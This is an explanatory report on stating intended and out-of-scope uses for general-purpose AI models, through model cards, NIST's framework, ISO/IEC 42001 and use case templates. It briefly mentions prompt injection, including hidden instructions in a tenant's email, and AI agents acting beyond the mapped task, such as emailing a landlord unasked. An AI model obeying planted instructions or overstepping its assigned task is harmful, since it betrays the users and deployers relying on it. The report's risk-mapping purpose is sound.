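# Stating Intended and Out-of-Scope Uses for General-Purpose AI Models

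## What an intended-use statement is and why general-purpose models make it hard to write

An intended-use statement is the part of an AI model's documentation where the developer says what the model is for, who should use it and what it is not for. It usually takes up a few lines of a model card, a short structured document that also covers the model's test results and limits. Risk frameworks, technical standards and laws now call for much the same information in other forms. The statement is easy to write for a model that does one job, such as flagging suspicious card payments. A general-purpose model has no fixed job, and its developer can write a statement without committing to anything.

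### Models, systems and uses

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. The same model may draft contracts for a law firm and write code for a games studio. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with narrow AI, which performs one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or classifying species of animals. The report also distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a product or service that someone builds around a model by adding an interface, instructions, tools and safeguards. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system because it combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The public mostly encounters systems, but a model card describes a model, and much of the difficulty in writing an intended-use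 statement comes from that difference.

A housing charity might put a chatbot on its website to help tenants write to their landlords. The company that trained and released the underlying model is the developer (EU law says "provider"). The charity is the deployer, the organisation or person that puts an AI system to use in a particular setting. The deployment context is who uses the system, for what task, in what setting, and with what access, tools and human checks. In this example, tenants without legal training write on their phones at home, the chatbot can look up housing law, and no lawyer reads the letter before it is sent.

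If a developer's model card lists letter-writing among the things the model is for, letter-writing is an intended use. Anything the developer says the model is not for, such as legal advice, is an out-of-scope use, whatever the reason. The model may be bad at it, nobody may have tested it, or the developer may think it harmful. Some out-of-scope uses are also prohibited uses, which the developer forbids by contract, licence or usage policy, however well the model performs them. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) gives the example of OpenAI, whose policies at the time disallowed generating content for electoral campaigns.

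The EU AI Act adds two terms, defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, as shown in its instructions, marketing and technical documents, so an exaggerated claim in an advertisement counts too. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that one can expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. An example is a tenant who pastes a court summons into the letter-writing chatbot and asks what to tell the judge.

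Developers of the most capable models often publish a system card, a longer release document that reports safety tests and safeguards for the deployed model. OpenAI published one for GPT-5, and Anthropic published one for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### A form designed for narrow models

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019. The card would be one or two pages long, with test results for separate groups of people and a section on intended use, which became the usual form of the intended-use statement. They objected that people learned about a model's faults only after putting it to use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and her later work with other researchers showed disproportionate errors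 for darker-skinned women. Buyers could learn little about such faults from the models' documentation, if there was any.

That section has three fields. Under "primary intended uses", the developer names the tasks as broadly or narrowly as it likes, such as recognising plants from anywhere in the world or only from the Pacific Northwest. Under "primary intended users", it states whether the model was meant for hobbyists or businesses, for example, which gives readers some idea of how well the model will handle different kinds of input. The third field, "out-of-scope uses", is inspired by warning labels on food and toys and by disclaimers in electronics datasheets. In it, the developer lists technologies that people might confuse with the model and related situations where they might be tempted to use it. One sample entry rules out texts shorter than 100 tokens (words or fragments of words).

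Both worked examples in the paper are small single-task models. One detects smiles in photographs. Its card lists the intended uses as describing images to blind people, finding smiling photos in a collection, and fun applications such as putting cartoon smiles on real pictures. The card rules out detecting emotion because the people who labelled the training pictures judged physical appearance and didn't know what anyone felt. The other model scores online comments by how likely readers are to find them toxic. Its card rules out fully automated moderation and judgements about specific individuals.

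The form is still used, although it was designed for a different kind of model. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) keeps the same three fields and adds the option of describing a model as "a general-purpose tool". The *Annotated Model Card Template* from Hugging Face, a website where many developers publish models, divides intended uses into direct use and downstream use. Downstream use covers what people do after training the model further for a task or building it into a larger application. Out-of-scope use still has its own field, and licence terms go in a separate document.

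### Three jobs for one statement

The most obvious purpose of an intended-use statement is to tell readers what to use the model for. Google's *Explore a model card* describes the intended-usage entry as help for developers who want to understand what a model does and why they might choose it over another. Even as guidance, the usual entry is incomplete. *Building Trust* (2024) points out that it covers who should use the model and for what, but not how.

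The same lines also assign responsibility. If the card rules out legal advice and a tenant loses a flat after following the chatbot's advice, the developer can point to the exclusion. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) argues that developers use such policies, which list prohibited uses, to shift responsibility and liability onto users. It expects the policies to restrain companies far more than individuals, because companies fear lawsuits. *Building Trust* views exclusions more favorably and calls for more of them. One of its sample entries states that a language model has no protections and that prompt injections, instructions that an attacker inserts into the text a model reads, are out of scope. Such an entry doesn't make the model safer, but it is honest. It tells deployers that they must deal with the problem themselves, and it spares people from reporting a fault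 that the producer will never fix.

The third job is to specify the conditions under which safety evidence holds. A test supports conclusions only about situations that resemble it, so someone has to write down what those situations are. *Setting AI in context* (2022), a case study at a supplier to the car industry, assumes that engineers must know the operating context before they can guarantee performance or safety. They record it as an operational design domain, the conditions under which an automated system is designed to operate. For driving, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) lists limits of environment, geography and time of day, as well as features of the road and traffic. A driverless shuttle's domain might be one business park, in daylight, on dry roads. Safety engineers set the same kind of boundary in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by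 evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The practice dates from the British nuclear industry of the 1960s. The standard definition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) ties the argument to "a given application in a given operating environment", so a safety case for the shuttle in the business park would not cover driving on a motorway.

Mitchell and colleagues had a version of this third job in mind when they wrote that the intended-use section can help frame the statistics in the rest of the card. But the jobs conflict. A developer that wants customers will describe the uses broadly, and one that fears lawsuits will want sweeping exclusions. Neither has much reason to write down the measurable limits that a tester needs.

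The toxicity card's intended-use sentence does the first job but not the third. It offers the model for "a wide range of use cases", including supporting human moderators and giving feedback to people who write comments. This tells a newspaper's comments editor what the tool is for. But the testers used artificial comments, made by swapping terms for groups of people into template sentences, and according to the card these cover only a small set of very specific comments. The editor cannot tell whether the results hold for long, sarcastic, misspelled comments about a local planning dispute. If the entry had read "for ranking English comments of under 200 words on news sites, for review by a human moderator", a tester could have reproduced each condition and the editor could have checked each one against the newspaper's own site. The card's exclusion of fully automated moderation does specify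 one such condition, the presence of a human.

### What changes when the model has no single task

The developer of a single-task model can at least see what a good test would be. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. The developer starts with a task and data that pair each input with a correct answer, holds some of the data back during training, and then counts how often the model gets the held-back cases right. The task is the obvious target of the test, the scope is definable because the developer knows what kind of input will arrive and what the output is for, and other people can repeat the test.

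The smile detector went through this procedure. Mitchell and colleagues ran it on held-back photographs of celebrities and counted four kinds of error, separately by gender and age. When the model labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. It also missed more real smiles among men as a whole. From these results, they could say that the model might suit an application that picks out "fun moments", where finding a smile matters more than noticing its absence, but might be a poor choice for a diverse group of people. They chose what to test based on the intended use, and the results let them describe that use more precisely.

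A general-purpose model breaks this loop, because other people choose its uses after release, and the possible uses are too many to list.

The developer writes the card before most of the uses exist, and what deployers do later can change how the model behaves. Wang and colleagues stress that further training and the wording of instructions can make one model act differently on what looks like the same task. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. A charity that gave its chatbot for tenants a kinder tone might unknowingly make it more error-prone too, and the developer's published results would look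 as good as before.

A good intended-use statement requires knowing both how a model fails and how people will use it, but no one in the supply chain knows both. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that developers know how their models fail but cannot see how people will use them, while deployers, often smaller and less technically able, adapt the models for the settings where harm occurs. Users understand their own purposes best but may never hear of the faults the developer found. Wang and colleagues argue that this division also weakens legal responsibility, which usually depends on foreseeing the harm; courts do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan over the phone. They do not conclude that developers should escape responsibility, since developers still control what they release.

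Even a developer that could foresee every use of a general-purpose model would have too many to list. Distinguishing only twenty tasks, ten kinds of user, five languages and three levels of human checking would produce 3,000 combinations, and real deployments differ in many more ways. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that without defined operating limits, the risk of general models becomes intractable to evaluate because they have so many applications and associated risks. IBM's catalogue of AI risks includes vague intended use as a risk in its own right, under the title *Incomplete usage definition risk for AI*. The entry explains that the relevant risks may change with the use, so a developer that has not specified the use may be unable to work out which risks to reduce. A model card that describes a model as "a general-purpose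 tool" can therefore be accurate without giving testers a specific use to test against.

Older models differ less sharply from general-purpose ones than Wang and colleagues suggest. The toxicity scorer had one task, yet its developer claimed a wider range of uses in the card than the test data covered. That developer did, however, have only one kind of input and one kind of answer to check, while the developer of a general-purpose model has many. Some of that narrowness returns when an organization builds a product for a specific purpose on a general-purpose model. The charity, for example, could write a precise statement of its chatbot's purpose and test the chatbot on real tenants' letters. It may lack the money or skill to do so, and it would still depend on the developer to tell it where the underlying model tends to fail.

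To find out when a statement of intended and out-of-scope uses can support an argument that its model is safe, a developer has to take the work in order. It first maps the context of use, writes up individual use cases, and drafts the intended-use section and the out-of-scope list from them. It then has to meet the disclosure laws, which also affect whether an exclusion is legally effective. Audits of other developers' documentation show where such statements tend to go wrong, and the developer can check its own statement against test results and how people actually use the model. After that, it can try to use the statement in a safety case and see how much of the argument still holds when the model has no fixed purpose.

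## Mapping the context of use with NIST's AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001

Before a developer can state what a model is for, someone has to find out who will use it, where, what they will do with its answers and what happens when an answer is wrong. Risk managers call this mapping the context. The housing charity with the letter-writing chatbot could do most of it in a few weeks by talking to tenants and reading old case files. The company that trained the underlying model probably doesn't know the charity exists, so it would struggle to do the same.

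The two best-known guides to this step are the AI framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from two international bodies, ISO and IEC. NIST's framework is free, voluntary advice. A company can pay an auditor to certify that it conforms to ISO/IEC 42001. Both guides suit the charity better than the developer.

### The state of NIST's framework

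NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* on 26 January 2023. *AI RMF Core* (2023), the framework's central chapter, divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Most organisations would settle their policies and responsibilities under "govern" and then start mapping, which provides the information needed to measure and manage risks later. After mapping, an organisation should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead with the system.

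NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice that now heads NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a landing page named after the US government's new term for AI, still listed the original framework when NIST updated the page on 30 September 2026. It also listed a concept note, released that April, for a profile on critical infrastructure. The 2023 wording is therefore still the version to use. The deletions would probably affect MAP 1.2, which calls for a demographically diverse team, more than the entries about use.

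### Six entries about use

NIST divides the map function into numbered outcomes, most a sentence or two long. NIST's *Map*, a chapter of the companion Playbook, adds suggested actions and questions for each. Six of the outcomes directly concern use. The invented entries below show what the charity might write about its chatbot and what the developer might write about the model alone.

| Outcome | The charity, for its chatbot | The developer, for the model |
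|---|---|---|
| MAP 1.1: purposes, users, settings, laws | Helps private tenants in England write to landlords about repairs and deposits. They write on their phones, often in a hurry. Housing and data protection law apply. | Drafts and edits text for adults at work and at home. We assume that each deployer works out which laws apply. |
| MAP 2.1: tasks | Asks up to eight questions, looks up the rule and drafts one letter of under 400 words. | We tested summarising, translation, drafting and coding. We did not test legal forms. |
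| MAP 2.2: knowledge limits and human oversight | In a trial, 2 of 50 letters gave a wrong deadline. No lawyer reads a letter before the tenant sends it. | Training data ends in March. The model sometimes invents legal citations, more often for small jurisdictions. |
| MAP 3.3: application scope | Repairs and deposits only. Anyone with court papers goes to the advice line. | Text in twelve tested languages. No control of other software. |
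| MAP 3.4: operator proficiency | Tenants need no training. Two caseworkers learn to spot wrong deadlines. | Deployers need staff who can test the model on their own cases. We do not check that they have them. |
| MAP 5.1: likelihood and size of impacts | About 16 letters a month with a wrong deadline, any of which could cost a tenant a claim. | Wrong legal information could do serious harm. We cannot estimate how often. |

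MAP 1.1 is the broadest of the six. NIST asks the organisation to understand and document the intended purposes, the likely settings, the laws and norms that apply there, the users and their expectations, the good and bad effects, and the assumptions behind all of this. The Playbook also includes the question of whether something other than AI would do the job. The charity may find that a printed template with blanks for the address and the fault serves many tenants just as well, but the developer can't answer the question because it has no single job for which to compare alternatives. The developer can still usefully write down its assumptions. For example, when the charity reads that the developer assumes each deployer will work out which laws apply, it learns that nobody has done this yet.

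Under MAP 2.1, the organisation defines the specific tasks the system will support and the methods it will use. NIST's examples are classifiers, generative models and recommenders, which are kinds of system more than tasks, so a developer could match them by entering "generative model" without telling readers anything about use. NIST gives better guidance in its Playbook, explaining that a clearer and narrower task makes benefits and risks easier to map. A developer can do this by naming the tasks it has tested and any obvious ones it hasn't tested.

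The developer has most to contribute under MAP 2.2, which covers the limits of the system's knowledge and how people will use and oversee its output. The charity can fill in the part about use and oversight. NIST says the documentation should help people make decisions and act on them. An entry about invented citations for small jurisdictions meets that standard, because a charity on the Isle of Man would know to test for them. "The model may make mistakes" is too general to meet it, since that is true of every model. Organisations following the Playbook also record under this heading the settings and conditions outside the intended use, so the out-of-scope list begins here.

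Under MAP 3.3, the scope should be based on the system's capability, context and category, and NIST advises keeping it narrow. According to the Playbook, large language models and open-ended chatbots that deal with the public carry many risks that are hard to map, because the tasks and settings vary. It recommends a chatbot that handles a single task and gives templated answers along a fixed path. The charity can partly follow this advice. A developer that fully followed it would no longer have a general-purpose model to sell, but it can limit the languages it supports, the tools the model may operate and the customers who get access.

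MAP 3.4 concerns the skill of the people who operate the system. The Playbook gives the example of doctors, who bring medical knowledge and don't need to learn data science. It suggests training materials, certification for operating the system within defined contexts, and clear information about what falls outside them. These measures suit a hospital, but anyone can operate a system on a public website, so the charity has to design for people with no training and apply the skill requirement to its caseworkers. The model's developer can state what it expects of deployers, but would need a contract or a test to enforce it.

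For MAP 5.1, the organisation estimates the likelihood and size of each effect from expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and outside feedback. The Playbook allows a red, amber and green scale, but the charity can be more precise. Suppose it expects to produce 400 letters a month. If 2 of 50 trial letters gave a wrong deadline, the error rate is 4%, or about 16 letters a month. But 50 is a small sample, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to about 55 letters a month. The charity might launch at 2 but surely not at 55, so it has a reason to check more letters first.

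The developer doesn't have the figure of 400. It may know from its own tests how often the model gets legal deadlines wrong, and it can describe how bad the consequences might be. To estimate how many tenants would be harmed, it would also need to know how many people ask about deadlines, how they phrase the question and who checks the answer.

In the Playbook's entry for MAP 1.5, which deals with how much risk an organisation will accept, NIST suggests that organisations consider a "no-go" decision if mapping the risk is prohibitively difficult. Read together with the remark about open-ended chatbots, this is an argument against releasing general-purpose models to the public at all, though NIST doesn't draw that conclusion and developers have continued to release them. In the same entry, NIST also asks which conditions and purposes count as "off-label", a medical term for prescribing a drug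 for a purpose that regulators haven't approved. A developer can answer this question more easily, because it can name a use it advises against without knowing all the others.

The lack of a known use also complicates validation after mapping. NIST takes its definition of validation from an older ISO standard, which requires objective evidence that a system fulfils the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". The charity can validate its chatbot under this definition, but the developer can validate the model only for the uses it has chosen to specify.

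### What the profiles change

A profile adapts the framework to one kind of technology or one industry. NIST released its generative AI profile (AI 600-1) on 26 July 2024. It keeps the wording of the framework's outcomes and adds actions for twelve risks, including confidently stated falsehoods and leaks of personal data. Under MAP 1.1, organisations should consider whether the system is for internal or external use, whether its scope is narrow or broad, whether the model will be trained further, and which data sources it will draw on. They should also document foreseeable illegal uses whose risk exceeds what they will accept.

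A developer can therefore answer "broad" instead of inventing an application. That is honest, but it doesn't map the context of use. The additions to MAP 3.4 are more practical. myctrl.tools' *MAP-3*, an online copy of the actions, includes checking whether operators and end users understand where content came from, and keeping tests of human proficiency separate from tests of the system's capabilities. The separation matters for the charity because a model that passes a law exam may still produce a bad letter, and the exam result is no evidence that a tenant would notice.

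*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, is mainly for developers of the largest models. NIST starts from intended purposes, but under MAP 1.1 the profile makes it a minimum expectation that a developer identify reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses, and their foreseeable effects. It also suggests describing each foreseeable use "or type of use case", which makes the job feasible. One entry on "legal letters for people without a lawyer" would cover the charity and hundreds of organisations like it, without the developer needing to know any of them by name.

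Barrett and colleagues' version of MAP 5.1 includes questions that a developer can answer better than any deployer. One is whether the same failure could occur in many important settings at once. If advice charities, councils and law firms all build on one model, the same wrong deadline can appear in letters from all of them, but each organisation sees only its own letters. Another question is whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The answer depends heavily on the model's abilities, so a developer can investigate it before the model has any customers. They recommend extensive adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to find dangerous abilities that a statement of intended use would not lead anyone to look for.

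They also offer a rule for dividing the work. An organisation should take on the risk assessment tasks for which it has enough information and ability to act, or much more than others in the supply chain. The rule is sensible, but a deployer as small as the charity may be unable to follow it. The profile's introduction acknowledges that it doesn't cover everything a particular industry or application needs, so the charity's share of the work will go undone if the charity can't do it.

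A deployer has some leverage over its supplier. The Playbook recommends, under MAP 4.2, treating third parties that prevent or hamper risk mapping as a sign of increased risk. If the developer's intended-use section is empty, the charity should record that as a sign of increased risk in using the model.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make the mapping harder still. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes a separate profile for them, which the same Berkeley centre published in February 2026. Agents can set their own sub-goals, so one that starts by drafting a tenant's letter might go on to email the landlord. That would take it outside the context the charity mapped, even though the tenant asked for nothing unusual.

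### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023 and two companion standards, ISO/IEC 42005 and 42006, from 2025, according to Schlenoff's keynote for a US standards conference. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and records an organisation uses to control its work with AI. Companies have long used management systems for quality and information security.

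Clause 4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to identify the internal and external issues that affect its work with AI, consider the intended purpose of the AI systems it develops, provides or uses, and determine its role in relation to them. The organisation must also identify its stakeholders and set the scope of its management system. Much of this resembles MAP 1.1, but clause 4 is about the organisation. A developer that doesn't know who its customers are can still complete clause 4, because it knows its own business, regulators and role.

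Clause 6.1.4 addresses actual use more directly. It requires the organisation to have a process for assessing how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. The assessment must account for the specific technical and social context of deployment and the jurisdictions involved. Clause 8.4 requires the organisation to repeat the assessment at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. The developer faces the same obstacle here as under NIST's framework.

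Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists controls, which an organisation adopts or leaves out with a written justification. One of the two that concern the intended-use statement, A.8.2, requires the organisation to determine and provide the information users need. The guidance for this control suggests including the system's purpose, its limitations, the need for human oversight, and any benefits or harms identified in the impact assessment for particular contexts or groups. A developer that followed the guidance closely would have most of the material for a good model card.

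Control A.9.4 requires the organisation to ensure that an AI system's use follows its intended uses and the accompanying documentation. It belongs to a group of controls on an organisation's own use of AI, not its customers' use, so in this report's example it falls mainly on the charity. If the charity adopted the standard, the control's strictness would depend on what the developer wrote in the model card. If the card ruled out legal advice, the charity would have to keep its chatbot from giving any, and an auditor could ask how it did so. If the card described the model as "a general-purpose tool", nearly anything the charity did would comply.

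ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on the impact assessment. An organisation should describe the system's purpose and its intended and unintended uses. It should also record the deployment environment, including places and languages, identify who might be affected, and consider the consequences of failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The charity's assessment would have to cover the tenant who pastes in a court summons, as well as state that the chatbot is for letters to landlords. The next step is to write up a single use in detail, and there are separate templates for that.

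### What a certificate attests

To certify an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001, an outside auditor reads its policies, interviews staff and samples records to check whether the management system meets the requirements and whether people follow it. ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for the auditors. Certificates normally last three years, with follow-up audits during that time, and cover only the work named in their scope.

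Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that the auditing firm Schellman had certified its AI management system. The certificate is evidence that Anthropic had a process for assessing the effects of its AI systems and kept records of it. The auditors judged that process, and a sound process can still produce a wrong assessment. They did not certify that Claude is safe for drafting tenants' letters or for any other stated use. The original audit could not have covered Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. A follow-up audit might sample that model's records, but it too would check whether staff had followed the procedure.

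A certificate still has some value for someone arguing that a use is safe. Suppose the charity relies on the developer's claim that it tested the model for invented citations. A certificate makes it somewhat more likely that the developer keeps records of its tests and corrects them when it finds errors. The charity still needs to see the test results and judge whether the tests resembled its tenants' questions.

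### Who fills them in and who reads them

Anyone in the supply chain can use NIST's framework. NIST expects some organisations to apply every outcome and others only a selection, and nobody checks which ones they apply. To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, however, an organisation has to meet all the main clauses and show its records to an outside auditor.

The public sees little under either scheme. The Playbook encourages organisations to tell outsiders what a system is and is not for, but NIST cannot require it. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation may share the results of an impact assessment where it considers this appropriate, but it will usually advertise the certificate and keep the assessment private. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers publish much of their documentation in material such as system cards, and withhold details that would help an attacker, such as security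 vulnerabilities. Without such disclosure, the charity could build on a certified developer's model and never see what that developer had mapped.

Both schemes also work best for an organisation with a known application. NIST's framework is "use-case agnostic", meaning it suits any industry, but an organisation needs a particular task and scope in mind to complete MAP 2.1 or 3.3. The same assumption appears in ISO/IEC 42001, both in clause 6.1.4, which refers to a specific context of deployment, and in A.9.4.

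Mapping the context of use is much easier for a deployer, such as a bank. OCC (2026), a framework for examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the US regulator of national banks, lists "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use" as the first of its sixteen components. A bank can list the actions a system may take, and an examiner can compare the list with what the system does. The regulator's guidance also ties risk to consequences more than to technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. A developer that knows only how advanced its model is would wrongly rate the advanced model as riskier.

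### The paperwork objection

A developer could complete every entry described above and learn nothing. According to Airia's *Working Checklists for the NIST AI RMF* (2026), a software vendor's guide, almost everyone does what they call a risk assessment before launch, but it is often a form that the system's own team fills in and files away for good, without review by anyone able to spot the gaps. This is easier with general-purpose models, because vague entries such as "generative model", "broad" and "adults at work and at home" are accurate. An ISO audit makes a missing assessment less likely, but an auditor who checks that one exists may not know enough about housing law to see that it is shallow.

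The usual reply is that such organisations are misusing the framework. NIST states that the Playbook is "neither a checklist nor set of steps" to follow in full. In *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, an analysis for the US advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, Fergusson (2023) reads the map function as instructions to act, including considering alternatives to AI and halting deployment when the risk exceeds the organisation's stated tolerance. The Playbook also guards against each failing that Airia describes by recommending that a team independent of the developers assess the impacts and that organisations keep testing whether their assumptions about the deployment context still hold.

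The reply is right about the text, but the text is voluntary, and an organisation that wants only the paperwork can skip the independent team. What happened after someone wrote the entry is more telling. If the charity writes "repairs and deposits only" and its programmer then makes the chatbot send court papers to the advice line, the entry has changed the product, and a tester can check whether the change works. The developer's note about invented citations has the same effect if it leads a deployer to test for them, but nobody can use the entry "generative model" to change or test a product in this way.

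## Writing up a single use case

A write-up of a single use is good enough if someone who has never seen the system can work out what might go wrong, for whom, and how badly. "Helps staff answer tenants" is too vague, because a reader can't tell whether staff check the answers before sending them, whether the system can look up a tenant's rent account, or what happens to an email about a gas leak. Several research groups have designed templates that prompt the writer for such details.

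### Use case cards

For decades, software engineers have planned programs with the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams. A UML use case is one thing someone does with a system to reach a goal, such as withdrawing cash from a machine. Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to AI in *Use case cards*. They wanted a short description that would let readers estimate a system's risk level under the EU AI Act, then a draft. That level depends mostly on what the system is for.

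Each card has a diagram and a table. In the diagram, a rectangle marks the edge of the system. Stick figures outside the rectangle represent the people and other systems that interact with the system, and ovals inside represent its functions, with the AI functions in blue.

The table matters more to someone judging risk. "Context of use" covers the conditions of normal use, and "scope" covers the function the card describes, each in at most 100 words. The primary actor is the person who starts the interaction, and the stakeholders are the other people it affects. "Main course" lists the steps in order, and "extensions" describes what happens when a step goes wrong. Three fields help determine the legal risk level: the type of product, whether the AI is a safety component (one whose failure could endanger people or property), and the application area, chosen from a list that marks areas such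 as recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk. Another field lists the United Nations development goals that the use supports, which adds little to a judgment of risk.

Hupont and colleagues' main worked example is a phone app that describes the surroundings aloud to people with impaired vision. The user presses a button on a pair of goggles to take a picture, and a synthetic voice might then say that four people are in the room and that the one on the left is John. Filling in the application area revealed a classification problem that would not have been apparent from the description "helps blind people understand their surroundings". Social assistance is not a high-risk area, but the app also recognises familiar faces, and remote biometric identification is high-risk. They conclude that a provider wanting the lower classification would have to remove face recognition.

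The weakest field is the last one, "open issues", where foreseeable misuse belongs. *Documenting use cases in the affective computing domain using Unified Modeling Language* (2022), a forerunner of the card, called this field by the plainer name "misuses". The phone app's entry rules out use by people who can see well, but the rest is mostly the provider's promises not to keep the pictures or use them for marketing. A reader might also want to know what happens when someone secretly uses the app to identify strangers.

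Six people developed the template in a two-day workshop: two policy experts and three scientific officers from the European Commission, and an outside UML specialist. They agreed that UML already covered most of what the draft law required, added the missing fields and produced five cards. Hupont and colleagues then showed three of the cards to 11 scientists who worked on EU digital policy. On five-point scales, the scientists rated the cards an average of 4.09 for ease of understanding and 3.82 for helping a reader assess the risk level. Five of the 11 thought a field was missing, and some confused the system with the use case.

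This is thin evidence, because the survey measured opinions of finished cards, not whether a company could fill one in or whether two readers would assign the same risk level. Other studies give reason for doubt. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) reports that 78 employees of a large international company struggled with the legal definitions and the law's scope when they used a web tool to apply the final Act's risk levels, although explanations and examples helped. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) points out that equally informed experts can disagree about whether a risk applies to a use, since the answer depends partly on which harms they consider. When three experts checked 50 outputs of the LITMUS risk-card generator, pairs of experts agreed 72% of the time on average. A good write-up can't settle such disagreements, but it can prevent those that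 arise because readers picture different systems.

### NIST's vocabulary for tasks

The writer of a use case card names the function in free text, so "assistant", "copilot" and "drafting tool" might mean the same thing or different things. *AI Use Taxonomy* (Theofanos, Choong and Jensen, 2024), published by NIST as AI 200-1, offers standard terms. It divides an AI system's contributions to a person's task into 16 activities: content creation, content synthesis, decision making, detection, digital assistance, discovery, image analysis, information retrieval, monitoring, performance improvement, personalisation, prediction, process automation, recommendation, robotic automation and vehicular automation. A task involves one or more of these. The terms don't depend on the technology or the industry, so people who evaluate monitoring in one field can borrow methods from another.

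Recommendation and decision making are especially worth separating. A system recommends if it suggests three dates for a plumber's visit, and decides if it picks the date itself. If a supplier upgrades a product from recommending to deciding, the task field has to change, even if the screen looks much the same.

Readers can learn little from the activities about how much harm an error would do. Theofanos and colleagues give two examples of content synthesis, summarising a book and converting doctors' unstructured notes. An error in converting the notes might harm a patient, which an error in the book summary is unlikely to do. The write-up has to show this difference in its other fields.

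### Prompt cards

Many products built on a general-purpose model involve no further training. Someone writes a prompt of instructions, examples and data, and sends it to a model that another company runs. *What You Prompt Is What You Get* (Caut, Zenebe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a prompt card for such applications. The card keeps the model card's intended-use section but drops its sections on metrics, training data and evaluation data. It replaces them with sections on the dataset that the application describes, the context (the instructions, examples and reference material in the prompt), how these parts fit together, and data security. Under data security, the writer records whether the application needs the internet, whether it could run on a local model, and what sensitive information it handles. The writer also names the exact version of the model, because an update can change the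 output even when the prompt stays the same.

One of their examples is a "football scout" that turns a player's statistics into a paragraph. According to its intended-use section, the application is mainly educational, and people might also use it to learn about men who played in England's Premier League in 2017–18. Professional scouting is out of scope, partly because the data are old but mainly because the application's functions are limited. Questions to the chat that don't concern the data are also out of scope.

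The reasons make this exclusion more useful than a bare ban, because a football club can see that newer data alone wouldn't make the tool suitable. But Caut and colleagues don't name the missing functions, so the club couldn't tell when the exclusion no longer applied. They also write, a few lines earlier, that a scout might use the text. A professional who finds an application called a football scout might reasonably stop reading there and miss the exclusion.

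### An invented example: a city housing office

In this invented example, the housing office of an Irish city lets 6,000 flats and receives about 6,000 emails a month from its tenants. It wants to use a general-purpose model to draft the replies. Unlike the charity in the earlier example, which helps tenants write to landlords, this office is the landlord, so a tenant will reasonably treat its reply as official.

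| Field | The office's entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Task | Draft a reply to a tenant's email about repairs, rent payments or appointments. In NIST's terms: information retrieval, content synthesis and content creation. |
| Users | Twelve housing officers who know the housing rules and have had half a day's training on the tool. |
| People affected | Tenants, some of whom read English with difficulty. Relatives and neighbours whom they mention. |
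| Setting | Office computers in working hours. About 25 emails per officer per day, in English. |
| Tools | The system can read the repairs log, the rent account and the office's published policies. It cannot send email, change a record or search the web. |
| Human check | An officer compares every date, sum and promise with the record, makes sure the draft answers each of the tenant's questions, and sends it. A supervisor rereads 50 sent replies a month. |
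| Foreseeable misuse | An officer sends drafts unread on a busy day. An officer asks the tool whether a tenant qualifies for a lower rent. A tenant puts hidden instructions to the model in an email. |
| Exclusions | Decisions or advice on eligibility, rent reductions or eviction. Emergencies such as gas leaks. Replies that no officer has read. Languages other than English. |

To test these entries, a reader can follow one email through the steps. The system looks up the tenant's records and drafts a reply, which an officer checks and sends. If the email reports a gas leak, it may wait hours for an officer to check the draft. The office can forbid its officers to use the tool for emergencies, but tenants will still report gas leaks by email. The product therefore needs a way to enforce the exclusion, such as a filter that alerts an officer and immediately sends the tenant the emergency number.

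Excluding questions of eligibility also matters for legal reasons. The list of application areas from Hupont and colleagues, which follows a draft of the AI Act, includes a high-risk entry for systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services. Even if an officer signs it, a draft telling a tenant that she doesn't qualify for a lower rent is much closer to that use than a reply about a plumber's visit. The office can make the exclusion more reliable by not giving the system access to income records.

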